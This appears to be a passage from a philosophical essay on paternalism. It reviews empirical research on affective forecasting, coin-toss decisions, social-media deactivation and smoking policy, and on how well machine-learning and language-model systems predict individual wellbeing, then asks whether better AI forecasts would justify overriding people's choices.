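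People can also exaggerate how happy their options will make them and still choose the best one. Suppose a woman expects one job to raise her happiness by 4 points and another by 2, when the real figures are 2 and 1. She still picks the better job. Her mistake hurts her only if she gives up too much to get it. Suppose the better job means moving away from her friends, which she correctly expects to lower her happiness by 1.5 points. She takes it because she expects a net gain of 2.5 points rather than 2, but she gains only 0.5, when the other job would have given her 1.

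### Is part of the error in the question?

In a typical forecasting study, the experimenter asks people to imagine an event, such as an election, and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days after it. At that later date, she asks how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people who have just imagined an election take the first question to be about how they will feel about the election, so their predictions and later reports would be about different feelings.

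Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, researchers asked 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain to predict, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be if Obama won. Just after he won, the researchers asked half of the students how happy they were in general and the other half how happy they were about the result. McCain's supporters had predicted about 3. Those asked about their general happiness were much happier than that, by 1.44 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and a difference of 0.8 counts as large). Those asked about Obama's victory were about as unhappy as they had predicted.

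Predicted and actual feelings about the election result correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.30 for general happiness. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers both camps together, and it was easy to predict that Obama's supporters would be more pleased than McCain's. Some students may also have reported their political opinions, which are easier to predict than a mood, although the question asked for the emotion they felt at that moment.

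The researchers also asked students how they had understood the general question, and at least three-quarters said they thought it was about the election. In another study, 181 students predicted how they would feel after an exam. When two extra questions made it clear that the researchers meant happiness in general, the overestimate disappeared among students who got at least the grade they expected and fell by two-thirds among those who did worse.

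The students made a different mistake about the exam. Sixty percent expected a grade in the A range, but 18 percent got one. They knew fairly well how a disappointing grade would feel, but most didn't expect to get one. Similarly, a smoker may have an accurate idea of what lung cancer would be like but be wrong about her chance of getting it, which is closer to the mistake Conly attributes to smokers.

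Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies with nearly 10,000 participants. When experimenters waited after an event and then asked people about their general happiness, people had overestimated the strength of their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations on average. When experimenters asked about feelings toward the event itself, the average overestimate was 0.37 standard deviations after a wait and practically zero when they asked at once.

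Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that this analysis left out studies that contradicted it and misclassified others. Their recount raised the figure for delayed questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53, and for immediate ones from about zero to 0.50. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered that each figure rests on only seven studies, so a few coding decisions can change it a lot. In a new experiment, one group saw only a short description of a newspaper article in which a child died, and guessed how bad the whole article would make them feel. Their guesses averaged 4.9 out of 9. People who read the article and answered immediately averaged 4.3, which was not significantly different. People who watched a neutral two-minute video before answering averaged 2.9.

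Levine and colleagues accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness, and dispute only how large the error is and what causes it. For a hedonist, this error matters most, because people spend so little of their lives thinking about any one event. It matters less to a desire theorist. On that view, a woman who badly wants her candidate to win isn't mistaken about her own good merely because the victory won't make her happier day to day.

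### Five years after the event

In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2019) used a long-running survey of German households to study events that matter more in most lives than elections and exams. They looked at people who had recently been widowed, lost a job, become disabled, married, separated or divorced. At their first interview after the event, these people predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer compared the predictions with the satisfaction the same people reported five years later.

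The predictions were wrong in systematic ways. After widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage, people seem to have misjudged their futures partly because they got used to their new situation more than they had foreseen. The widowed recovered further than they expected, and some of the happiness of a new marriage faded. Unlike the students, who were imagining the event from a distance, these people were already living with it and still misjudged how they would feel over the next few years.

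The comparison can include only people who were still answering the survey five years later, so it would miss anyone whose disability had become too severe for them to take part. This could make recovery look more complete than it was. More importantly for the welfarist, most of these people had not chosen what happened to them. Newlyweds had chosen to marry, but being less satisfied than they expected doesn't show that they would have been better off single.

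Some philosophers think predictions must fail for the largest choices. L. A. Paul argues that a person cannot imagine what having a child will be like for her, because the experience will change what she cares about. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* tests this idea by sorting existing forecasting studies into those about transformative experiences and those about ordinary ones. It reports no systematic difference in accuracy between the two groups. If that is right, people predict how a baby will make them feel about as well as they predict the effect of lesser events, though feelings are only part of what Paul had in mind.

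### What happened when people let a coin decide

To find out whether people choose worse than they could, a researcher needs to know how they would have fared if they had chosen differently. Comparing people who quit their jobs with people who stay doesn't show this, because the two groups differ in many other ways. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) addressed this problem with coin tosses. He set up a website for people struggling with a decision. They picked a question, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, and the site tossed a simulated coin to advise them whether to make the change. In a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, and he surveyed the participants again after two and six months.

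Many of them followed the coin toss. On important decisions, people who got heads, which meant making the change, were 11 percentage points more likely to make it than people who got tails. Six months later, the heads group was also about a quarter of a point happier on a ten-point scale. Since the coin changed the decisions of only about one person in nine, Levitt divides the difference in happiness by the difference in behaviour, which gives a gain of about 2.2 points for each person who made a change because of the coin. This calculation assumes that the coin affected happiness only through what people did.

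The estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly 0.9 to 3.4 points. Some figures for single decisions are hard to take literally. Quitting a job because of the coin appears to have raised happiness by 5.2 points out of ten, with a margin of error from under 1 point to nearly 10. At two months, the gain for important decisions was small and could easily have been chance. Minor decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, showed no clear gain at either date.

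The participants were an unusual group, mostly young, male and highly educated. Many were fans of Levitt's books and podcast, and all were willing to consider settling a serious matter by a coin toss. The study was also designed for people who were undecided. Even if people who can't decide whether to divorce do better by leaving, we can't conclude anything from that about couples who have never considered it.

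Many participants also stopped replying. Levitt received 13,935 surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six, partly because the project ended before some were due. This would not distort the result if the same sorts of people dropped out after heads as after tails. To check, he asked friends and relatives whom some participants had named in advance. People who had obeyed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply than people who had defied it (86 against 81 percent at two months), so he probably overstates how many followed it. But for important decisions, he found no sign that happy people replied more often after heads and unhappy people after tails, which would have produced a false gain in happiness.

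So there is fairly good evidence that these people were choosing worse than they could, by staying where they were for too long. But this evidence is awkward for paternalists, because laws that protect people from themselves usually hold them back from risks, and Levitt's participants seem to have been too cautious already. Nor did anyone who knew better choose for them. They had chosen to consult a coin toss, and its result was random.

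Almost 500 of the tosses were about whether to quit smoking. The estimated effect on happiness was a gain of 1.4 points at two months and a loss of 1.1 at six, but neither estimate is precise enough to rule out a large effect in the opposite direction. Yet people who tried to quit because of the coin toss were more likely to say, at two months, that they had made the correct decision. Some of them may have been proud of a sensible attempt that did not make them happier. Ruth wouldn't have visited the website, because she has no trouble deciding.

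Participants were also poor at predicting what they would do. Before the toss, some said they were certain to make the change. Two months later, only about 80 percent of the people in this group who got heads had made it, and fewer than half of those who got tails had.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Levitt's participants were unsure what to do, but people can also misjudge things they do every day without hesitation. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their reported wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with users who kept their accounts.

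Their behavior afterwards is more telling. They kept using Facebook much less than the others, and they asked for less money to give it up again. If they had already known what life without Facebook was like, four weeks of it should not have changed their minds. Some of them must have been overrating what they got from it, or using it out of habit.

The sample leaves out the people who valued Facebook most. The researchers asked everyone how much money they would need to stay off Facebook for four weeks, and randomized only those who named less than $102, about 61 percent. People who asked for more might have missed it badly. The participants also knew they had deactivated their accounts, so some may have felt better because they expected to.

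Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran two larger experiments before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They compared people who left a platform for six weeks with people who left it for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. They also found signs that the benefit of leaving Facebook was mostly among people over 35, and that of leaving Instagram mostly among women under 25.

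The mistake is therefore small, at least on average, and may not be a mistake at all. The people who left Facebook for four weeks in 2018 knew less about the news at the end. Arneson counts knowledge as a good in itself, and a user might reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to keep up with politics and her cousins. Anyone applying Conly's test would need to count those losses as well as the gain in mood before using it to support any restriction.

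### Taxes, bans and smokers' happiness

Economists have also studied what happens to smokers when a government makes smoking more expensive or less convenient. They can't simply compare smokers before and after a tax rise, because the rise makes some people quit and leaves a different group of smokers, perhaps more addicted or fonder of smoking. Instead, they usually follow people whose age, education and other characteristics make them likely to smoke, whether or not they do, and compare them with people who are unlikely to.

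*Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2005) used surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that in both countries likely smokers became happier relative to other people when cigarette taxes rose. The reason may be that many smokers want to smoke less and the tax helps them do so. The result would be hard to explain if smokers were already doing what suits them best, because a tax would then only cost them money. *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being* (Leicester and Levell, 2016) found a similar but modest improvement from taxes in Britain, and weaker evidence on public smoking bans.

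Odermatt and Stutzer reached a different result about prices in an earlier article, *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (2015), which covered 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011. Higher cigarette prices were associated with lower life satisfaction among likely smokers. Bans on smoking in places such as restaurants made little difference to life satisfaction overall, but smokers who wanted to quit became more satisfied with their lives.

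The studies disagree about taxes, and I would not base a policy on any one of them. All of them infer whether someone smokes from their other characteristics, and a government that raises tobacco taxes may also be doing other things that please or annoy the same people. The difference between smokers who want to quit and those who don't seems more reliable, because one would expect it. A woman trying to quit is glad when nobody at the next table is smoking, while Ruth only has the inconvenience of going outside. None of the studies tested a ban on selling cigarettes.

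### Asking someone who has been there

If people are poor at imagining how they will feel, they might do better to ask someone who has already had the experience. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this with students about to go on a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile and imagined how much they would enjoy meeting him. Others learned only how much another student had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. A second experiment, in which students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, had the same result.

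Nearly all the participants and independent judges wrongly thought that information about the event would be more useful than another person's reaction to it. According to *Time* magazine, people still preferred to rely on their own predictions after seeing how inaccurate those predictions had been.

The experiments were small, with 25 students in one and 88 in the other. The students were about the same age, went to the same university, and would probably have agreed about most five-minute dates. The method should work less well where tastes differ more, as they do over careers and smoking. It also requires someone who has already had the experience. Many people can tell Ruth how they felt after quitting, but most of them quit because they wanted to.

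The other student only reported how her own date had gone, and the listener used that report to make a better prediction for herself. The result therefore doesn't show that other people know better than we do what will make us happy. A stranger who tries to choose for someone else is in a much weaker position, because she has to guess what the other person is like. Participants in Ambuehl and colleagues' experiments did this badly because they overestimated how much strangers shared their preferences.

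A welfarist could still point out that people ignore such reports, so merely offering them won't do much good. That is a fair point about speed dates, where the students had no good reason to trust the photograph more than the report. Ruth has a better reason to discount a report. Her sister could introduce her to a neighbour whose doctor made him give up smoking last year, and who says he hardly thinks about it now, but he would have no way of telling her whether he used to enjoy smoking as much as she does.

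## How well can algorithms and AI assistants predict a person's wellbeing?

Ruth's neighbour is only one man, and his life may have little in common with hers. A computer could compare her with tens of thousands of people and give most weight to those who resemble her. If it could forecast more accurately than Ruth how happy she would be with and without cigarettes, her sister would have much stronger evidence than one neighbour's story.

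### What a forecast needs

Most researchers who try to predict wellbeing use life satisfaction as their measure. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year, asks people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives, all things considered, from 0 to 10. The polling firm Gallup asks Americans to imagine a ladder that runs from the worst possible life for them to the best, and to say which step they stand on. Other questions are about feelings, such as whether someone smiled or worried the day before.

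These questions suit some theories of welfare better than others. The ladder lets each person decide what the best life for her would be, so a desire theorist can use it, while a hedonist would prefer the questions about feelings. Arneson's list of goods also includes achievement and understanding, which none of these questions covers, so on his view even a perfect forecast of Ruth's life satisfaction would leave out part of her good. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2022), in *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning*, claim only to predict people's answers and take no position on how those answers relate to underlying feelings.

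The forecaster also needs data about the person, and a test on people whose answers were not used to build the model. With enough variables, a model can fit almost any set of past answers and still predict new ones poorly. Researchers therefore fit, or "train", a model on some of the people in a survey and test it on the rest.

The usual score is R-squared, the share of the variation between people that the model accounts for. Suppose four people rate their lives 4, 6, 8 and 10. If we know nothing else about them, our best guess for each is the average, 7. These guesses miss by 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the squared misses add up to 20. A model that guesses 7, 7, 8 and 8 misses by 3, 1, 0 and 2, and its squared misses add up to 14. This is 6 less than 20, or 30% less, so the model's R-squared is 0.30. A perfect model scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a model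 tested on new people can score below 0.

A model with an R-squared of 0.30 predicts people's answers only a little better than guessing the average would. If answers typically lie 2 points from the average, the model's predictions will still typically miss by about 1.7 points.

### With and without cigarettes

Suppose a model correctly predicts that Ruth will rate her life 7 next year if nobody interferes. Before taking Ruth's cigarettes away, her sister also needs to know how Ruth would rate her life without them, which could be 6 or 8. The difference between that rating and 7 is the causal effect of interfering. Ruth will live through only one version of next year, so nobody can observe the effect on her directly.

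A model trained on surveys can be good at predicting wellbeing but useless for judging whether a change would improve it. Suppose smokers are less satisfied than other people on average. The model will rightly lower its forecast for Ruth if her record lists her as a smoker. But perhaps people smoke because they are poor or lonely, and would be just as poor or lonely without cigarettes. Changing "smoker" to "non-smoker" in Ruth's record would then raise the forecast, even though quitting would not make her more satisfied.

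Experiments such as Levitt's coin tosses avoid this mistake by comparing groups that differ only by chance, but they measure average effects. If half of all smokers would gain a point by quitting and the other half would lose one, the average effect is zero, which is the wrong prediction for every one of them. A legislature has to make one rule for everybody and may have to rely on averages, but an assistant advising Ruth would need to work out whether she would gain or lose by quitting.

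### Six years in a teenager's life

How satisfied Ruth is at fifty will depend partly on what happens to her before then, and researchers have found events in people's lives surprisingly hard to predict. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues organized a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, and they published the results in 2020. The competition used data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Competitors received data up to the child's ninth year and tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship.

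The competitors submitted 160 models, and according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), all performed poorly. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes the best models as only slightly better than guessing the average for everyone. They also only modestly outperformed a simple regression using four variables that an expert picked.

To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023; final version 2024). They distinguish learning error, which arises when a model has too few cases to find the pattern in its data, from irreducible error, which would remain even if the model had found the pattern exactly. Irreducible error exists because people with identical records still turn out differently, partly because important things happen after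 researchers collect their data. For example, a girl whose data were collected at nine may lose her father at twelve.

To test whether Salganik's six outcomes were unusually difficult to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tried to predict 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the model they selected did no better than predicting the average. For the typical outcome, a regression with a single variable had an R-squared only 0.01 lower than the best model's.

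Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The R-squared was 0.62 for a teenager's height and 0.53 for household income. But even for height, the elaborate procedure did no better than a model that used only the child's sex and height at age nine. Height and income change slowly or in a regular way, which is probably not true of how a particular woman adjusts to life without cigarettes.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods to make predictions six years ahead, and they note that newer methods or shorter time spans might give better results. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. Given a person's history up to some point, the model correctly predicted the next recorded event 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for the best older method. It correctly predicted both the event and the person's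 age 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent.

This is a real advance, mostly in predicting when events will happen. But some of the events are easy to guess because they nearly always follow another event, as the end of military service follows its start. Ruth's sister could also know that Ruth will retire at sixty-four without knowing how much Ruth will enjoy retirement.

### A million answers about life satisfaction

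*Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how well algorithms predict wellbeing itself. It uses surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. With the variables that researchers usually include, such as age, income, health and marital status, an ordinary regression had an R-squared between 0.10 and 0.13. The best algorithm, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, reached 0.13 or 0.14.

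They then added nearly everything else in the surveys except questions about wellbeing or mental health. The best algorithm now reached 0.24 in Britain, 0.28 in the United States and 0.32 in Germany. Adding questions therefore helped much more than using a more advanced algorithm. Oparina and colleagues conclude that about 0.30 is the most an algorithm can reach with surveys like these. The variables that mattered most were familiar ones, such as health, money, close relationships, and whether someone worries a lot.

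These models estimate how satisfied a person is now rather than forecast how satisfied she will be. They use her other answers in the same survey, which already include whether she is ill or divorced. Anyone forecasting Ruth's satisfaction ten years from now would have to guess those things too.

The models also depend mainly on lasting differences between people. In the 2022 version of their paper, Oparina and colleagues followed the same people over several years and separated each person's usual circumstances from temporary changes in them. Nearly all the most useful variables described usual circumstances. The exception was a change in whether health problems limited what the person could do. Giving up smoking would be a change from Ruth's usual life, so the models would be of little use in predicting how it would affect her wellbeing.

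Bad feelings were easier to predict than good ones. In the American data, the best algorithm accounted for 46 percent of the variation in pain, worry, sadness and anger on the previous day, but only 30 percent of the variation in happiness, joy and smiling. A hedonist therefore has somewhat better estimates for preventing misery than for increasing joy.

### Asking a language model

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, including many accounts of how people's lives went, so they might pick up things that a survey misses. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models descriptions of 64,000 people in 64 countries and had them predict each person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average,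 compared with 1.37 for a plain regression.

The regression had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on other people's answers to the same question. But the language models' mistakes are also worrying. The models did worst with people who rated their lives 4 or below, whom a welfarist would most want to help. All four also gave too little weight to how free people felt to run their own lives, though people who felt freer were considerably more satisfied in the surveys. An assistant with this fault might tell Ruth's sister that Ruth would hardly miss having the choice.

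In another experiment, the researchers gave the four models invented findings, such as that having a dinosaur companion affects life satisfaction. Three of the models then extended the findings to new cases based on how similar the wording was. Pataranutaporn and colleagues infer that the models rely more on associations between words than on an understanding of what makes people satisfied.

Those models are now old. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer ones on 93,901 people. He was interested in how widely the guesses varied, and found that they varied much less than people's real answers. Among people with similar incomes, the spread was 24 percent too small for Gemini 3.8 Flash and between 53 and 60 percent too small for the other five. (Three of the six ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so this may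 not be the best they could do.)

A forecaster who knows little about a person should stay close to the average, so a narrow spread of predictions is not necessarily a fault. If a regression has an R-squared of 0.30, its predictions will vary about 45 percent less than the real answers, even when it makes the best possible use of its data. The predictions from Powdthavee's own regressions also varied too little. The language models may have had too little information about each person, in which case a model's prediction for Ruth would mostly be an estimate for people like her.

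Powdthavee also tried something close to what Ruth's sister would want to do. He changed only the income in 2,000 of the profiles and had Claude Sonnet 5 guess again. The guess rose by 0.15 points for each step up a ten-step income scale. One could change "smoker" to "non-smoker" in the same way and get an answer at once. But Powdthavee did not compare these guesses with what happens to people whose incomes actually rise, and he warns that data from language models may give poor estimates of an intervention's effects.

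### Imitating one person

An assistant might do better if it knew much more about Ruth than a survey profile contains. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in long surveys. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives a person's interview and survey answers and predicts how that person would answer further survey questions.

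The model's answers matched the participants' own 72.8 percent of the time. Giving everyone the most common answer would have matched 59.3 percent of the time, and participants who answered the same questions again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. The model therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people as well as they matched themselves. With only a person's age, sex, race and similar facts, it scored 60.4 percent, so nearly all the improvement came from what people had said about themselves.

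The imitations were worse at predicting what people did. Participants also played five games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and surveys did not improve the model's predictions of these choices, which were about as far off as if it had predicted the average choice for everyone.

The imitations also reacted too strongly to changes in their circumstances. In five psychological experiments, the effects on the imitations were typically about five times as large as the effects on the participants they imitated, though the model got the order of the five effects nearly right. An assistant with the same weakness might correctly tell Ruth that quitting would affect her more than changing brands, but greatly exaggerate how much quitting would affect her.

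Other attempts have been less successful. *Who are you?* (2026) tested "digital twins" built from more than 500 answers per person. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the person's own, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation. Park and colleagues' results look better partly because they counted matching answers, which gives a model credit for answers that most people would give anyway. But their imitations also had much higher correlations, about 0.64 on questions with ordered answers, so the interviews, the choice of questions or the model probably also made a difference.

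*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could predict individuals' personality scores, warns that a low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual. If most people rate their lives between 6 and 8, a model that predicts 7 every time will rarely be far wrong, even though it does not distinguish one person from another. *Who are you?* describes a test in which models imitated a volunteer's private messages. The models were much better at convincing strangers than at convincing people who knew the volunteer.

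*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that matching someone's questionnaire answers is a narrow test and does not follow the person over time. This matters for Ruth because a faithful imitation of her would share her mistakes. If she wrongly expects to be miserable without cigarettes, the imitation will make the same prediction, and her sister will learn nothing that she couldn't have learned by asking Ruth.

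### The machine against the person

The important comparison for the welfarist is between a machine's forecast of how Ruth will fare and Ruth's own forecast. Nobody seems to have published a study that makes this comparison for wellbeing. The studies above compare models with other models, or with people's reports of how they are doing now.

The closest evidence is about predicting births rather than wellbeing. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) had 147 researchers compete to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. They scored each model from 0 to 1, rewarding it for identifying people who had a child and penalizing it for naming people who didn't. A regression that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64. The best model scored 0.76, and only 38 percent of the models beat the regression.

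So a model predicted births better than people's own plans did, but those plans were among its inputs. When Sivak and colleagues removed them from the best model, its predictions became substantially worse. Other competitors used official records on about six million people, which did not include anyone's intentions, and their best score was 0.59. Births were rarer among those people, which lowers the score. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the one with the survey answers still predicted better.

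People's intentions may predict their happiness less well than they predict births, because a couple can act on a plan to have a child more easily than someone can act on a plan to be content in five years. After some events, a model might also predict people's wellbeing better than they do themselves. The widowed Germans in Odermatt and Stutzer's study tended to recover further than they expected, and a model could correct for such a regular error by raising their forecasts. Liu and colleagues trained their model on the same German survey, so researchers could probably compare its predictions with people's own.

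### What current assistants can do

The best AI systems now do programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. No study has shown that this ability carries over to forecasting one person's life. It might not, because such forecasts are much harder to check. A computer can check a proof or test a program at once, and developers can use the result to improve the model. It takes years to check a forecast of how Ruth will feel at fifty, and nobody can check a forecast about the choice she didn't make.

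An assistant could have a different advantage from observing what its user does all day. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that infers people's motives from their computer activity. It might detect, for example, that a student keeps taking on commitments that leave her no time to learn what she says she wants to learn. Twelve people let it observe them for at least four days, then rated its help as better at meeting their underlying needs than a comparison system's.

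In a separate test, raters found its conclusions about people much deeper than those of an earlier method, but scored them slightly lower on average for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72, on a scale from -3 to 3). The experiment was about finding useful things for an assistant to do, and did not test forecasts of anyone's wellbeing. Zhao and colleagues also repeat other researchers' warning that AI systems tend to model what we do rather than our state of mind. If Ruth orders cigarettes every Friday, an assistant can easily predict next Friday's order even if it has no information about whether she is glad that she smokes.

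### How much is chance?

Better data and methods will improve these forecasts, but only up to a limit. Sivak and colleagues tried to estimate that limit for births by simulating a population in which only age, relationships, intentions and luck determined who had children. Luck covered whether a couple conceived in a given month, whether the pregnancy survived, and whether contraception failed. A model given everything except the luck scored between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception.

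The best real model scored 0.76, so there is some room for improvement, though part of the gap may come from kinds of luck that the simulation left out, such as meeting someone at a party. Larger samples would not help much, since the survey models improved little after about 1,000 people and the models using official records after about 100,000.

Asking people the same question twice gives a rough limit on how well any model can predict life satisfaction. If someone says 7 this week and 8 two weeks later, though nothing in her life has changed, no model could have predicted the difference. Based on such tests, Oparina and colleagues estimate that an R-squared of 0.30 is about half the achievable maximum. On that estimate, models already account for about 30 percent of the variation in people's answers, better data and methods might account for another 30 percent, and the remaining 40 percent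 can't be predicted.

Researchers measuring overall life satisfaction can treat that 40 percent as noise. A hedonist can't dismiss all of it, because a bad mood on Tuesday makes Tuesday worse. The limit also applies to how people feel at the time of the survey. It must be lower for forecasts years ahead, since more can happen in the meantime. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) names unobserved shocks during such gaps as one of the main obstacles to predicting lives.

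Ruth's assistant might gain more from one well-chosen fact about her than from data on another million strangers. The Dutch survey covered fewer than 1,400 people, but it gave better predictions than the records of six million because it included whether people wanted a child. The most useful thing to ask Ruth may be how she felt the last time she went a month without smoking, if she ever has.

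## Does better prediction strengthen the case for overriding choices?

Suppose Ruth's assistant could forecast her happiness far better than she can, and had a long record of being right about people like her, including people who had to give up something they enjoyed. No assistant is known to do this today. Ruth expects to be miserable without cigarettes, but the assistant forecasts that over the next ten years she would rate her life at 7 out of 10 if she keeps smoking and at 8 if she stops, even if somebody else makes her stop.

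If the forecast had instead put Ruth at 7 with cigarettes and 6 without them, her sister would have lost her best argument for throwing them away. So better prediction strengthens the case for interfering with people only when they are choosing badly, and even then it answers only some of the objections.

### Which objections depend on who knows best?

Mill relied heavily on the idea that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. He thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly. If the assistant predicted Ruth's happiness better than she could, much of this argument would fail. She would still know things the assistant did not, such as how the first cigarette of the evening tastes, but by assumption it forecasts better without knowing them.

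Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, names Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as defining figures in this defence of free choice. He thinks AI can still respect free choice through what he calls choice engines, which recommend options suited to a particular person. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critical reply, suggests that the greatest danger of choice engines is that they work. It argues that if freedom of choice rests on the claim that the chooser knows best, AI disrupts that claim "by knowing better".

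Some practical doubts about lawmakers would weaken too. Hausman doubted that they could discover anyone's true preferences, and Ambuehl's experiments showed that people readily assume strangers share their tastes. A legislature with good forecasts would have less need to guess. But Mill's argument that people need practice at choosing would still apply, and more strongly to someone who consults an assistant about everything than to someone who can't buy cigarettes.

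Darwall's objection doesn't depend on who knows best. Like the daughter with the broccoli, Ruth can tell her sister to back off whether or not her sister's forecast is accurate. Feinberg's appeal to sovereignty and Groll's right not to have others act for one's good without authorization don't depend on who knows best either. If being a better gardener doesn't excuse a trespasser, neither does consulting an excellent gardening assistant.

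The charge of insult is harder to classify. Cornell thinks a paternalist expresses the idea that she knows better, but Ruth's sister can override Ruth's choice without thinking this. She may be just as bad as Ruth at predicting happiness and defer to the same assistant about her own life. This makes it less plausible that she ranks her judgment above Ruth's. But she has decided that the forecast should settle the matter, while Ruth has decided that it shouldn't. The assistant's record of predicting happiness doesn't show which of them is right.

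A good forecaster would also let soft paternalists interfere more often without giving up their principles. If Ruth smokes because she wrongly expects to be miserable otherwise, her choice rests on a factual error, and a soft paternalist may at least make sure that she hears the forecast. If she hears it and doesn't believe it, she is a little like the man who refuses to believe that his drink is antifreeze. But one point out of ten is a much smaller harm than poisoning, so Feinberg would apply a lower standard to her choice before leaving her alone. If she believes the forecast and would still rather smoke, she has a better claim to be left alone than before, because she now knows how much worse off smoking makes her.

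### Can choosing make something good for you?

A welfarist can have a reason to leave adults alone even if those adults are not good judges. *Autonomy and Settling*, a philosophy article in *Utilitas*, rejects the usual view that adults are exempt from paternalism because they are autonomous. It appeals instead to the good people get from settling, which means committing to some things and building their lives around them. Such commitments matter even after a person gives them up, as having once been a Catholic is more important to who someone is than having occasionally eaten kale.

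This could explain why parents may overrule a child, who has settled very little, but not a grown woman who reasons no better. The argument is supposed to hold even if we become sceptical about people's capacity for autonomy in general, as we might if a machine kept predicting people's lives better than they could.

Suppose Anna could become a doctor or a cellist, and the assistant forecasts that she would rate either life at 8. Neither is better for her yet. If she chooses the cello and spends ten years on it, most of what she wants will involve music, and a place at medical school would no longer do her much good. Her choice will have partly determined what is good for her. If her parents had put her into medicine instead, she might never have committed to it, and might have rated that life at 6 rather than 8.

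A good enough forecaster could allow for this, but it would have to forecast how Anna would fare as a doctor against her will, which may differ from how she would fare as a doctor by choice. Settling affects what we should forecast, but it doesn't show that we should ignore the forecast. If the assistant forecasts a 6 in music and an 8 even in a medical career her parents forced on her, an appeal to her future satisfaction favours medicine.

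Anna could still object that this 8 holds only if she comes to care about medicine, which she doesn't now. A desire theorist has to decide whether her good depends on the desires she has now or on those she would acquire, and he can't settle this with a forecast.

*Autonomy and Settling* does not claim that paternalism is always wrong. It accepts that a religion is much more likely than a preference for driving without a seat belt to be a commitment, though it finds some argument against even trivial interference. Ruth's smoking is probably closer to the seat belt preference. Mara has built her life around climbing, so closing the north face would take away something she has settled on.

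### Husbands, careers and sisters

Conly weighs only costs and benefits, so her view is a good test of which objections to paternalism would remain if ignorance were no longer an obstacle. She would leave marriage and careers to the individual, partly because nobody knows enough to make these choices for other people, and partly because people value the search itself. Accurate forecasts would remove the ignorance, but people would still value finding a spouse or career for themselves.

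Suppose the assistant forecasts that a woman engaged to Sam would rate her life at 6 if she married him and at 8 if she married Tom, who is willing. On Conly's test, the state could forbid her marriage to Sam if the ban would benefit her more than it harmed her, counting her grief, her resentment and the value to her of choosing. These harms may always outweigh the benefit. But if they didn't, Conly would have to allow the ban. Anyone who thinks it would wrong the woman even then must appeal to something Conly leaves out.

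Conly could reply that such a ban horrifies us because we have lived with governments that know nothing about our fiancés. She could add that telling the woman about Tom would be enough. This is sensible, but it makes the woman's freedom to marry Sam depend on how well telling her would work compared with stopping her.

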